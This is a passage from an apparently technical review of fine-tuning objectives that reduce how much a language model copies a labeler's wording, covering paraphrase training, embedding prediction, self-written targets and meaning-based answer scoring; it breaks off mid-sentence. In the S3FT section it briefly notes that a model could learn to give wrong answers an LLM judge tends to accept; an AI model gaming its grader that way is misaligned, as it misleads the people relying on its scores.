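Another approach keeps cross-entropy but changes the reference each time the model sees an example. Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, used a second model, a paraphraser, to reword the reference during training. If the reference is "The tortoise beat the hare", the paraphraser assigns probabilities to possible first words of a paraphrase, picks one at random, and continues in the same way. The translation model learns to match the paraphraser's probabilities at each step *t*:

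$$L_t = -\sum_{v} p_{\text{para}}(v \mid y, y'_1, \ldots, y'_{t-1})\, \log p(v \mid x, y'_1, \ldots, y'_{t-1}).$$

Here *y* is the original reference, *y*′ is the paraphrase so far, and the sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. The paraphraser's probabilities replace the single correct token used in ordinary cross-entropy, so several continuations, including synonyms, can earn credit.

BLEU rose by 1.2 to 7.0 points on twelve small datasets of translations into English, of 8,000 to 47,000 sentence pairs each. The benefit shrank as the data grew, probably because a larger dataset already contains many ways of saying similar things. For Bengali, the gain was 3.7 points with 25,000 pairs, 0.8 with 100,000 and a statistically insignificant 0.1 with 132,000. Training took about three times as long.

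Varying the paraphrases was important to the result. When Khayrallah and colleagues instead added one fixed paraphrase of each reference to the training data, BLEU still rose on the ten datasets that came from a news site, though usually by less than with varied paraphrases. On the other two datasets, one Swahili and one Tagalog, BLEU fell about two points below training without paraphrases.

The paraphraser has habits of its own, and the loss rewards the model for learning them. A model that minimized this loss perfectly would give each wording the probability

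$$p^*(y' \mid x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, p_{\text{para}}(y' \mid y),$$

which averages the paraphraser's output over the references that labelers might have written. Take Ana and Ben, the two labelers who each use a favorite phrasing 85 percent of the time. Suppose that a paraphraser receives their answers and, whichever one it gets, writes "It closes at nine" (or eight) 70 percent of the time and each of the other three phrasings 10 percent. Knowing whether Ana or Ben wrote the reference is now worth nothing, where before it saved 0.621 bits per answer. But a model that starts with equal probabilities for the four phrasings can still lower its wording loss from 2 bits to 1.357 by learning that the paraphraser likes "It closes at nine". The labeler's style has given way to the paraphraser's.

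Khayrallah and colleagues compare their loss to distillation, with the paraphraser as the teacher. Their paraphraser had learned from the output of a Czech-to-English translation system, so its preferences probably partly reflected that system's style.

The exchange is usually incomplete. Khayrallah and colleagues trained on the original reference half of the time, which in the example would leave the labeler's name worth 0.234 bits. Real paraphrasers also keep some features of the original. A paraphrase can't reveal more about the labeler than the reference did, because the paraphraser knows nothing else about that person, but it can reveal almost as much. Sun and colleagues found this when their classifier identified models from paraphrases of their answers. Training on paraphrases could therefore teach a model the paraphraser's word choice along with the labeler's answer length and order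 of points.

### Predicting an embedding instead of words

Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, removed words from the prediction step altogether. Their system at Meta splits a text into sentences and converts each one into an embedding with an existing encoder called SONAR. The model reads the embeddings of the earlier sentences and predicts the next one, and a decoder turns the prediction back into text. In the simplest version, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted embedding *ẑ* and the actual one *z*:

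$$L = \lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert^2.$$

SONAR covers 200 languages and is designed to give a sentence and its translations similar embeddings, so this loss should depend little on language. It is less clear how much the loss depends on wording within a language. SONAR's training included reconstructing sentences from corrupted versions, and Barrault and colleagues judged their way of splitting texts partly by how closely the decoded sentences matched the original words. An embedding must retain much of the phrasing to allow such reconstruction.

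Squared distance also handles uncertainty about content badly. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, explain that the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of all the possible targets. Even this prediction leaves an error equal to the targets' variance. If *Z* is the embedding of the reference, *K* its content class and *X* the question, the variance splits much as the entropy of an answer does:

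$$\operatorname{Var}(Z \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Z \mid K, X) \mid X\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid K, X] \mid X\big).$$

The first term on the right comes from different wordings of the same answer. A good encoder makes it small by placing paraphrases close together, so averaging over them does no harm. The second term comes from answers with different content. If the pharmacy closes at nine on 90 percent of days and at eight on the rest, the best prediction lies a tenth of the way from the embedding of "nine" to that of "eight". That point may not correspond to any sensible answer, and unlike a predicted probability, it doesn't show that eight o'clock has a 10 percent chance.

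Barrault and colleagues anticipated this problem and also built versions that can represent several possible next sentences. According to *Distillation of Meta’s Large Concept Models Paper*, a summary of their results, the squared-distance model scored 0.482 out of 1 for the coherence of its text. A version that chose from a fixed set of codes scored 0.847, and one based on diffusion, the gradual noise removal that image generators use, scored 0.968. An ordinary token-predicting model of the same size did better still. InfoQ (2025) reported that a larger concept model with 7 billion parameters outperformed Llama-3.1-8B on a summarization test, but Meta acknowledged that the approach was far from matching the best language models.

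A worse failure, called *collapse*, is possible when the encoder learns at the same time as the predictor. The encoder can then reduce the error by giving "nine" and "eight" the same embedding, and eliminate it by giving every text the same one. SONAR can't collapse this way because Barrault and colleagues kept it fixed.

Dinh and Vo observed collapse in a text version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a method from computer vision in which a network predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image. They hid spans of one to five tokens and trained the model only to predict the embeddings of the missing tokens. Its predictions stopped improving, and later its embeddings of new text became nearly identical. In a separate comparison using 3 million sentences, this model classified film reviews as positive or negative with 50.0 percent accuracy, which is chance. BERT,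 trained on the same sentences to give probabilities for the missing words, reached 81.9 percent. These results don't rule out embedding prediction for SFT, where the target is a complete answer instead of a short span, and the question may largely determine that answer's content.

### Adding an embedding term to cross-entropy

Later methods mostly avoid collapse by keeping a loss on tokens. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict sentence embeddings, but passes each prediction through SONAR's decoder and applies cross-entropy to the resulting token probabilities. This removes the need for diffusion, but it again rewards the model for matching the exact words of the reference.

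Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, add an embedding term to the standard loss. They mainly use data with two views of the same content, such as a description of a search pattern in English and the same pattern in code. The model has to write the code token by token as usual, and also to predict its embedding from that of the description:

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda\, d\big(\operatorname{Pred}(\operatorname{Enc}(\text{text})),\, \operatorname{Enc}(\text{code})\big).$$

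Enc produces an embedding, Pred predicts the code's embedding from the text's, *d* measures the mismatch by cosine similarity, and *λ* sets the weight of the new term. In one comparison, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on search patterns rose from 57.3 to 71.5 percent. Gains elsewhere were often smaller. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 44.3 to 45.0 percent on grade-school math, and the Llama model from 20.1 to 21.6 percent on factual questions.

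These gains don't show that the model became less sensitive to wording. For the search patterns, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so an equivalent pattern in different notation would have counted as wrong. The cross-entropy part of the loss also fell about as far with the new term as without it. The loss still rewarded the model for predicting the labeler's exact string as much as before, and the new term also rewarded it for relating the two views.

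In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a model on groups of five paraphrases and had it predict the embedding of each from the one before. After ordinary fine-tuning, it classified the sentiment of reviews better than a model whose first stage of training had used only cross-entropy. This suggests that the extra loss term can help a model recognize what paraphrases have in common, but the test used fixed labels such as "Good" and "Bad", so it couldn't show whose style the model would use in a free-form answer.

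The additional term roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Skipping it on half to three quarters of the batches avoids much of that increase and, in the researchers' tests, often raised accuracy for the same amount of computation. However, the method can be sensitive to how the mismatch is measured. Using straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity reduced accuracy on search patterns to 2.2 percent.

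### Successors in 2026

Several projects extended these ideas in 2026, generally by adding to the usual objective. *DLLM-JEPA* combines an embedding term with the loss of a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked text, and warns that the cosine term alone could collapse to a constant. *ER-JEPA* adds experience replay to LLM-JEPA and tests it in LoRA fine-tuning. In *Semantic Tube Prediction*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero propose an extra term that encourages a model's internal states to follow locally straight paths through a text. They aim for the model to learn more from the same data, not to give credit for paraphrases.

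Other work has replaced freely varying embeddings with a learned set of codes. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) reports that adding layers that predict such codes raised average benchmark scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that assigns probabilities to the codes, which lets it represent several possible continuations. The model then averages the codes, weighted by those probabilities, so it can still blend alternatives, but only within the space the codes span.

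Large language models still learn mainly from token probabilities. Dinh and Vo wrote in July 2026 that predicting embeddings alone had not become a standard way to train on text, and that recent JEPA variants for language models add embedding prediction to a generative loss. The largest models in Huang and colleagues' LLM-JEPA experiments had 8 billion parameters. The leading laboratories disclose little about their losses, so some may use embedding prediction privately. But if they add it to cross-entropy, the cross-entropy term would still reward the model for matching the labeler's wording.

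## Rewriting the target in the model's own words

Cross-entropy rewards the labeler's wording because the labeler wrote the target. Another remedy keeps the loss but trains on a *self-written target*, which expresses the reference's content in the model's own words. If the labeler wrote "The pharmacy closes at 9 p.m." and the model would normally say "It's open until nine," the model trains on its own sentence. Most researchers who do this want to prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old abilities while learning a new task, but the method also makes the loss reward the model's style instead of the labeler's.

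There is a mathematical reason to train a model on its own correct answers. Nobody can compute the ideal content loss, −log *p*(*k* | *x*), exactly, but its gradient is easier to estimate. Since *p*(*k* | *x*) is the sum of the probabilities of the strings in *k*,

$$\nabla \log p(k \mid x) = \sum_{y \in k} \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(k \mid x)}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x),$$

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The fraction is each string's share of the class, so the right-hand side is an average over the model's own correct answers. If a developer samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with cross-entropy, the average update is the same as for a loss that rewards only content. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, use this identity to support treating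 a model's own correct solutions as the ideal training data.

The identity holds only while the samples come from the current model. It also doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong, where the content has to come from the reference.

### S3FT

Gupta and colleagues designed selective self-to-supervised fine-tuning (S3FT) to use the model's own answers where possible and the reference where necessary. It builds a new dataset before training starts, in up to four steps per question:

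1. The model answers the question without seeing the reference.
2. An equivalence judge compares this answer with the reference. If the two match, the model's answer becomes the target.
3. If they don't match, the model reads the reference and rephrases it. If the judge accepts the rephrasing, that becomes the target.
4. If the judge rejects the rephrasing too, the reference itself becomes the target.

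The model then trains on these targets with ordinary cross-entropy. Gupta and colleagues compared S3FT with SFT on the references and with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method from Yang, Pang and colleagues' *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024). SDFT skips S3FT's first two steps and has the model rephrase every reference.

The tasks were grade-school math (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP) and a version of Natural Questions (NQ) in which the model answers from a given paragraph or recognizes that the answer isn't there. The model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

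| Results for S3FT and its rivals, in percent | GSM8K | MBPP | NQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy before training | 40.3 | 22.2 | 64.7 |
| Accuracy after SFT on references | 53.4 | 32.8 | 60.0 |
| Accuracy after rephrasing every reference | 54.8 | 35.8 | 67.1 |
| Accuracy after S3FT | 56.9 | 39.4 | 67.1 |
| S3FT targets: model's own answers | 49.5 | 30.2 | 66.0 |
| S3FT targets: rephrased references | 42.1 | 32.4 | 25.6 |
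| S3FT targets: original references | 8.4 | 37.4 | 8.1 |

S3FT beat SFT on all three tasks. On NQ, SFT left the model less accurate than it had been before training.

The NQ result is the least secure because a language model judged the answers. For math, a program compared the final numbers, and for Python it ran the code against tests. The NQ judge was another copy of the Mistral model that the researchers were training, and its verdicts matched people's on 86 percent of 200 sampled answers. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, that answer becomes a training target. The same judge scored the final test, so a model could gain points by learning to give the kind of wrong answer the judge tends to accept.

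S3FT also reduced forgetting. Before training, the model averaged 64.6 on four general tests. SFT on GSM8K, MBPP and NQ lowered that average by 4.4, 2.7 and 5.8 points, respectively, while S3FT lowered it by 2.5, 1.0 and 2.5. The largest losses were on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, where the model's score fell from 59.6 to 48.0 after SFT on GSM8K and to 53.7 after S3FT on the same dataset.

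### Does unfamiliar wording cause forgetting?

The usual explanation is that a reference in unfamiliar wording contains many improbable tokens, and the large updates they cause alter parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. If so, more familiar targets should cause less forgetting. Yang and colleagues found that as the proportion of rephrased references in the data rose, the trained model's answers stayed closer to the original model's, and its scores on other tasks fell less.

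In one experiment, supervised fine-tuning on reference answers for calling software functions lowered Llama-2-7b-chat's score on a separate programming test from 13.4 to 9.8 percent, while training on answers the model had rephrased raised it to 15.2 percent. The rephrased answers also led to a slightly higher score on the function-calling task itself (36.6 versus 34.8 percent). But on MagiCoder, a programming dataset, the original answers did slightly better (18.9 versus 18.3 percent).

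Some of what looks like forgetting may be a change of style. GPT-4 preferred the Llama model's answers to those of an older model 66.0 percent of the time before the Llama model was trained, 23.4 percent after SFT on GSM8K, and 66.7 percent after SFT on GSM8K with rephrased references. A model that copies the style of human-written math solutions could lose many of these comparisons without losing any knowledge. Yang and colleagues found that scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed with either kind of target.

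*Selective Self-Rehearsal* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger contrast, using a forerunner of S3FT that lacks the rephrasing step. The method uses the model's own answer as the training target when that answer is acceptable. The researchers trained a Mistral model to decline questions that a given document couldn't answer. After training on one dataset, the model's average score on four general tests fell by 16.7 points with SFT and by 2.3 with Selective Self-Rehearsal. Human raters scored the SFT model slightly higher on new questions from that dataset (3.03 out of 4 versus 2.95), but much lower on questions from an unfamiliar dataset (1.83 versus 2.78).

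Self-written answers might also be better in substance, such as by explaining more steps. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested this by having GPT-4 add detail to human-written solutions, either in its own style or in the human author's. Mistral-7B, trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems, scored 57.4 percent with GPT-4's style and 50.6 percent with the human style. For Llama-2-13B, the scores were 40.2 and 39.6 percent, so style alone made little difference. GPT-4's style was not the student models' own, but it was more predictable to them than human wording.

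A model can still forget what it knew when it trains on targets in its own words. *MixSD* (2026) taught models facts about invented people, places and organizations. Qwen3-4B's average on five general tests fell from 82.6 to 43.2 percent after SFT on the reference targets, but only to 76.4 percent when the model wrote each target itself after being shown the fact. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did worse with self-written targets, its average falling from 56.5 to 8.6 percent, compared with 14.3 percent after SFT on the references.

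*MixSD* addresses this by drawing some of the tokens from the same model without showing it the fact, which brings the targets closer to what the model would ordinarily write. When about half of the tokens were drawn this way, the small model kept an average of 40.3 percent and still recalled 97 percent of the new facts.

### A teacher that has read the reference

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the name SDFT for a different method, which has no fixed target. As in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the student answers the question, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward those of a second copy, the teacher, that has also read the reference. If *y*′ is an answer written by the student and *y* is the reference, the loss is

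$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \log \frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y' \mid x, y)} \right].$$

This is the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's. The researchers got better results by swapping the two distributions at each token. The method is *on-policy*, meaning the student trains on text it has just generated, so the teacher can correct the student's own mistakes.

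The teacher's prompt asks for a response of its own instead of a copy of the reference. On a task that required calls to software tools, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42 percent of the problems alone and all of them as the teacher. The teacher's distribution was also only 0.68 nats from the original model's, while SFT on the references moved the model 1.26 nats away. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

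When Shenfeld and colleagues taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, it answered 89 percent of questions entirely correctly, compared with 80 percent after SFT. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, the figures were 98 and 80 percent. Training took about four times as long as SFT. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with this method than with SFT, apparently because it was too weak to make good use of the reference when acting as the teacher.

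The student can also copy wording that makes sense only for the teacher. A teacher that has read a reference or a passage may begin with "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...", and the student sometimes wrote the same phrases when it had been given no text or example. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed these phrases by ignoring the loss on the first few tokens, which they call a heuristic fix. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) traces this kind of leakage to the loss itself, which trains the student to match predictions that depend on information it doesn't have.

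*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the earlier finding that showing a teacher a solution changes its style more than its mathematics. With a correct solution in view, the log probabilities of style tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore" changed by 0.263 on average, compared with 0.083 for numbers and mathematical symbols. The teacher gave higher probability to shorter, more assertive phrasing.

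To reduce this effect, Pan and colleagues also showed the teacher a wrong solution, labeled as correct, and used the difference

$$\log p(y'_t \mid x, \text{correct solution}, y'_{<t}) - \log p(y'_t \mid x, \text{wrong solution}, y'_{<t}),$$

where *y*′<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the student's answer up to token *t*. Any change in style that comes from merely having a solution cancels out. The wrong solutions came from the student, however, so if the correct one comes from a labeler, the labeler's personal habits appear on only one side and need not cancel. They would cancel better in the variant where both solutions come from the student.

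### Gold-Conditioned Distillation

In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) keep the informed teacher but return to training on the reference text, a method they call Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD). The teacher's prompt contains the question, the full reference and an instruction to repeat the reference, while the student's contains only the question. The training program then feeds both models the reference token by token, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

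If *q*ₜ(*v*) is the probability that the teacher gives to token *v* at position *t*, and the reference has *n* tokens, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{v} q_t(v) \log \frac{q_t(v)}{p(v \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}.$$

If the teacher were always certain of the reference token, this would be ordinary cross-entropy averaged over the tokens. But the teacher leaves some probability on alternatives, such as "influenced" where the reference has "impacted", so the student gets partial credit for them. The alternatives don't always mean the same thing. Another pair in the study is "create" and "get", which can be different operations in a software tool call.

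The teacher starts as a copy of the student, and its parameters move 1 percent of the way toward the student's after each update. Neither copy has to generate text during training, so GCD takes less compute than the on-policy method.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on tool use, where it already had some skill, and on questions about recent news, where it had almost no knowledge. The columns for old tests show its average score on five general tests after training.

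| Results of Zhu and colleagues, in percent | Tool use | Old tests after tool use | News | Old tests after news |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 52.6 | 66.0 | 0.3 | 66.0 |
| SFT | 66.0 | 64.0 | 48.3 | 60.5 |
| On-policy SDFT | 35.1 | 66.0 | 5.8 | 65.1 |
| GCD | 67.0 | 64.8 | 45.8 | 61.9 |

With on-policy SDFT, the model kept the most old ability, but it learned very little about the news and got worse at using tools. When a model knows nothing about a subject, most of its own answers are wrong, so the teacher's guidance is about how to continue a bad answer. The model learned the news best with SFT. On two smaller Qwen models, GCD scored slightly higher than SFT on the news, with 38.0 versus 36.8 percent on one and 38.8 versus 35.5 percent on the other. Across four models and four other tasks, GCD had the best average for each model, although SFT won six of the 16 individual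 comparisons, by at most 1.2 points.

The poor news results for on-policy SDFT seem to contradict those of Shenfeld and colleagues, who taught a model new facts. The experiments differed in scale. Zhu and colleagues used 400 questions, while Shenfeld and colleagues generated a question-and-answer dataset about five times the size of their 200,000-token collection of articles. Trying several learning rates for SDFT hardly helped, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether more data would.

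GCD still teaches a model most of the labeler's word choices. Zhu and colleagues looked at positions in the tool-use data where the teacher gave the reference token a probability of at most 85 percent. The average probability of that token was 10 percent in the original model, 94 percent after SFT and 86 percent after GCD. The initial teacher gave it only 55 percent, but the teacher changes along with the student during training, so the target changes too. Keeping the teacher fixed might prevent some of this. With a fixed teacher, accuracy on tool use was 65.0 percent, still above SFT's 60.8 percent, but accuracy on the news fell below SFT's.

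### Continuing from the labeler's opening

A reference can also help a model without giving it the whole answer. Wang and colleagues show the model the beginning of a reference solution and let it write the rest. They train on the completed solutions that pass a check, or on the whole reference if no attempt passes.

How much to reveal involves a trade-off. A longer opening makes success more likely but leaves less for the model to put in its own words. Let *d* be the probability that the model completes the solution correctly in a way that differs from the reference, and let *S* be minus the log probability of the part of the reference it replaces. For one attempt, the KL divergence *D* from the resulting training data to the model's own correct solutions is

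$$D = -\log p(y \mid k, x) - dS + (1-d)\log(1-d).$$

The first term is exactly the wording loss of the reference. The last term is always between −0.37 and 0, so the best opening is roughly the one that makes *dS* largest. Suppose *S* is 100 with no opening, and the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, so *dS* is 1. An opening that lowers *S* to 50 and raises the success rate to 40 percent increases *dS* to 20. An opening that leaves almost nothing to write, with an *S* of 10 and a success rate of 90 percent, increases *dS* to only 9, so the easiest continuation is not the best one to train on.

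Wang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Reference Guidance (ARG), learns how much of the reference to reveal based on the results of earlier attempts. They used it in reinforcement learning on math problems when all eight of the model's initial attempts had failed. They measured how many problems from five competitions Qwen3-4B could solve at least once in 12 tries.

| Treatment of questions the model failed | Solved at least once in 12 tries |
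|---|---:|
| No extra help (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 64.0% |
| Add the whole reference | 56.7% |
| Let the model try eight more times | 60.0% |
| ARG | 67.3% |

Adding the labeler's complete solutions worked worse than giving no extra help. This fits the view that unfamiliar wording makes a poor target, though a full solution may also contain steps that the model can't yet follow. ARG beat the best rival method, which also used openings from the reference, by only 0.7 points for this model and 2.7 points for Qwen3-8B.

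### What remains of the labeler

All of these studies measured accuracy, forgetting or both. None trained students on references from different labelers and tested whether a classifier could still tell the students apart, as Sun and colleagues did after ordinary SFT, so we can only infer how much of the labeler's identity each method removes.

A target that the model wrote without seeing the reference takes none of its wording from the labeler. But the labeler still decides which content counts as correct. If the labeler wrongly believes that the pharmacy closes at eight, the judge will reject the model's correct answer, and the model will then restate the labeler's mistake in its own words.

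A rephrased reference can keep much of the original, such as the order of the points, the length and the choice of details. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) applied the same steps as S3FT to about 48,000 math problems, with ten attempts at each of the first two stages. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved a problem alone, its solutions had an average log probability of −83, compared with −184 for the references. When it had to read the reference and retell it, the averages were −259 for its retellings and −281 for the references, so the retellings were only slightly more natural for the model. These problems were harder, which may explain some of the difference.

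*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) offers another explanation. A rewrite may be natural for a model with the reference in its prompt but not for the same model given only the question. Moving further from the reference can also change the meaning, as *RAFT* (2026) warns. A strict judge prevents this but leaves more of the original references in the training data.

Those original references are concentrated on questions the model couldn't answer even with help. In S3FT, they made up 37.4 percent of the Python targets. A model trained on such a dataset could learn to use its own style on familiar questions and the labeler's on difficult ones. This would be unfortunate if imitating the labeler's style also leads the model to imitate the labeler's beliefs, because it would do so mostly on the questions it knows least about. No one appears to have tested whether models learn this pattern.

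In the methods with an informed teacher, the student's prompt never includes the labeler's text, but the teacher's predictions depend on that text. In GCD, the student also trains on the reference itself, so it learns which words tend to follow the labeler's words. ARG keeps the labeler's opening in the training target and counts it in the loss, although a model can often recognize a labeler from the opening.

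*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes a teacher prompt that would probably retain less of the labeler's style. Instead of a reference, the teacher sees a corrected version of the student's own solution. A critic model copies the correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones, in the student's style. Some benefits of self-distillation may not depend on the reference. According to *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), several studies found gains even when the teacher didn't see a solution to the question being answered.

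### A style inherited from earlier labelers

Most of these experiments start with an instruction-tuned model, so the model's "own words" partly reflect the style of the people and models that wrote its earlier training data. If one of the models that Sun and colleagues trained on ChatGPT dialogues then wrote its own targets for a new task, it would be training on a style learned from ChatGPT. This would reduce the new labeler's influence on the wording but not ChatGPT's.

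Self-written targets can also strengthen that style. Suppose a model answers "It closes at nine" 60 percent of the time, "At nine" 20 percent, and gives the wrong hour in the other 20 percent. A loss that rewards only content scores both correct answers equally, but its gradient on each one's score is proportional to that answer's current probability. If the model has a separate score for each answer, one step of size 1 raises the score of "It closes at nine" by 0.15 and that of "At nine" by 0.05, and lowers that of the wrong answer by 0.20. The probabilities become 65.1, 19.6 and 15.3 percent, so the more common wording becomes more likely and "At nine" slightly less likely, even though both are correct.

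S3FT generates one answer per question from the original model by always choosing the most probable next token, then reuses that answer throughout training. The loss on that question is lowest when the model gives all of the probability to that exact wording. Zhao and colleagues instead pick at random among the correct answers the model sampled, which better preserves the variety of its wording.

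On-policy SDFT appears to preserve some variety in what the model can do. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave models up to 128 attempts at each problem, their method still had an advantage over both SFT and the original model, which would be unlikely if it had only made the model repeat its most common answers. They also found it hard to use the method to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. The teacher is the same model with a reference in its prompt, so it tends to keep the model's existing way of writing, even when the developer wants to change it.

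## Scoring answers by meaning, in tests and in training

When a model answers in its own words, the scorer must be able to tell whether the answer is right. S3FT used an equivalence judge to choose its training targets, and developers also use such judges to grade tests and to set the reward in reinforcement learning. The model gains nothing by guessing the labeler's phrasing unless the judge rejects some correct wordings, in which case the model has a reason to learn which ones the judge accepts.

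### Four answers and five scorers

Suppose the question is "What time does the pharmacy close?" and the reference is "The pharmacy closes at 9 p.m." The table shows scores for an exact copy, a paraphrase, a more specific answer and a wrong one. The last two rows show what each method's rule implies, not the output of a real model.

| Scorer | "The pharmacy closes at 9 p.m." | "It's open until nine" | "Nine, but the prescription counter closes at eight" | "The pharmacy closes at 8 p.m." |
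|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 1 | at most 0.82 | about 0.58 | at least 0.83 |
| Two-way entailment | same | same | different | different |
| Model judge that sees the reference | match | match | match | no match |

Exact match never accepts an answer with the wrong time, but it rejects both correct answers that use other words. The F1 score for word overlap is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers, usually after dropping punctuation and articles. The wrong answer shares four of its five remaining words with the reference, while the paraphrase shares none. A common rule counts any score above 0.5 as correct, which would accept the wrong answer and reject both correct ones.

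Averaging word embeddings, much as Wieting and colleagues did for their training reward, doesn't fix this. The calculation is simple if the words within a sentence have unrelated vectors of equal length. The wrong answer has five of the reference's six words, so its cosine similarity is at least 5/6, or 0.83. The paraphrase has four words, so its similarity can't exceed 4/√(4 × 6), or 0.82, even if each word is a perfect synonym for one in the reference. Encoders that read the sentence as a whole can do better, but changing a single digit may move the embedding very little.

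Two-way entailment counts two answers as the same if each implies the other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applies this test in the context of the question, so that "Nine" can imply the full sentence. The paraphrase passes the test and the more specific answer fails, because the more specific answer implies the reference but the reference implies nothing about the prescription counter.

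A model judge can follow a looser rule. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) uses instructions that require an answer to contain at least as much information as the reference and allow it to contain more. A judge following this rule would accept the remark about the prescription counter, and might accept it even if the model had made it up, because the instructions tell the judge to check only whether the answer matches the reference, not whether it is correct.

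### Grouping answers by entailment

Farquhar and colleagues used two-way entailment to detect answers that a model makes up arbitrarily. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group. If the two implied each other, the answer joined that group. If it matched no group, it started a new one. They then computed the entropy over the groups, which they call *semantic entropy*. It is low when the model keeps giving the same answer in different words.

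Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted mistakes better than ordinary entropy over strings. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer received higher confidence 79 percent of the time with semantic entropy, compared with 69 percent with ordinary entropy. Much of the apparent uncertainty in a model's probabilities is therefore uncertainty about phrasing.

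But the grouping can be too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The two dates don't each imply the other, so they formed separate groups. Counting each answer equally gives an entropy of 0.92 bits, though most people would see no disagreement.

Farquhar and colleagues needed another scorer to decide which answers were correct. Word overlap was adequate for short phrases but failed for full sentences. A fifteen-word answer that contains a one-word reference gets an F1 score of only 2/(15 + 1), or 0.125. They used GPT-4 instead, and showed it the question and the reference.

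### How well judges agree with people

Chandak and colleagues compared this kind of judge with the alternatives. Simple agreement rates would have been misleading. If 70 percent of a model's answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a perfect grader 70 percent of the time. They therefore used Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

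Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if both graders accepted answers at random, at the average of their two acceptance rates. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the judge that accepts everything scores −0.18.

The first test used a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to hard competition math problems, where a program can reliably compare mathematical expressions. The table shows how closely other grading methods agreed with that program.

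| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Model must judge each multiple-choice option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option to which the model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |

Giving the judge a reference answer matters far more than using a larger judge. With a reference, the judge only has to recognize a paraphrase or convert a unit, rather than work out the answer itself.

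Two of the researchers graded about 800 ordinary-language responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The larger judge models, when given the reference answer, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model came close. Judges without the reference did worse, and more than 80 percent of the errors made by the strongest of them were wrong answers marked as correct.

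These results cover the easier cases. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a single correct answer. This removed more than a third of the graded questions from each test and left relatively few MMLU-Pro questions about law, history or psychology. The graders also followed the same conventions as the judge, such as accepting extra information and numerical errors of up to 1 percent. High agreement therefore shows that a model can apply a given rule for matching answers, but the rule may not suit every question. The results also don't cover advice or explanations, where two good answers may have little content in common.

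### Tests that depend on the author's phrasing

Many tests avoid judges by checking which of several fixed options a model gives the highest probability. Holtzman and colleagues had shown that this penalizes options with unusual wording. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured how much it can distort a comparison between models. They trained one 1-billion-parameter model on English documents and another on the same documents translated into Spanish and back. The two training sets contained the same facts in different words, apart from translation errors.

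On HellaSwag, the passage-continuation test, the first model scored 44.5 percent and the second 40.1 percent. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, they scored 72.3 and 70.0 percent.

The researchers' remedy, ParaEval, has another model write about five paraphrases of every option. Each option then gets the score of its most probable wording:

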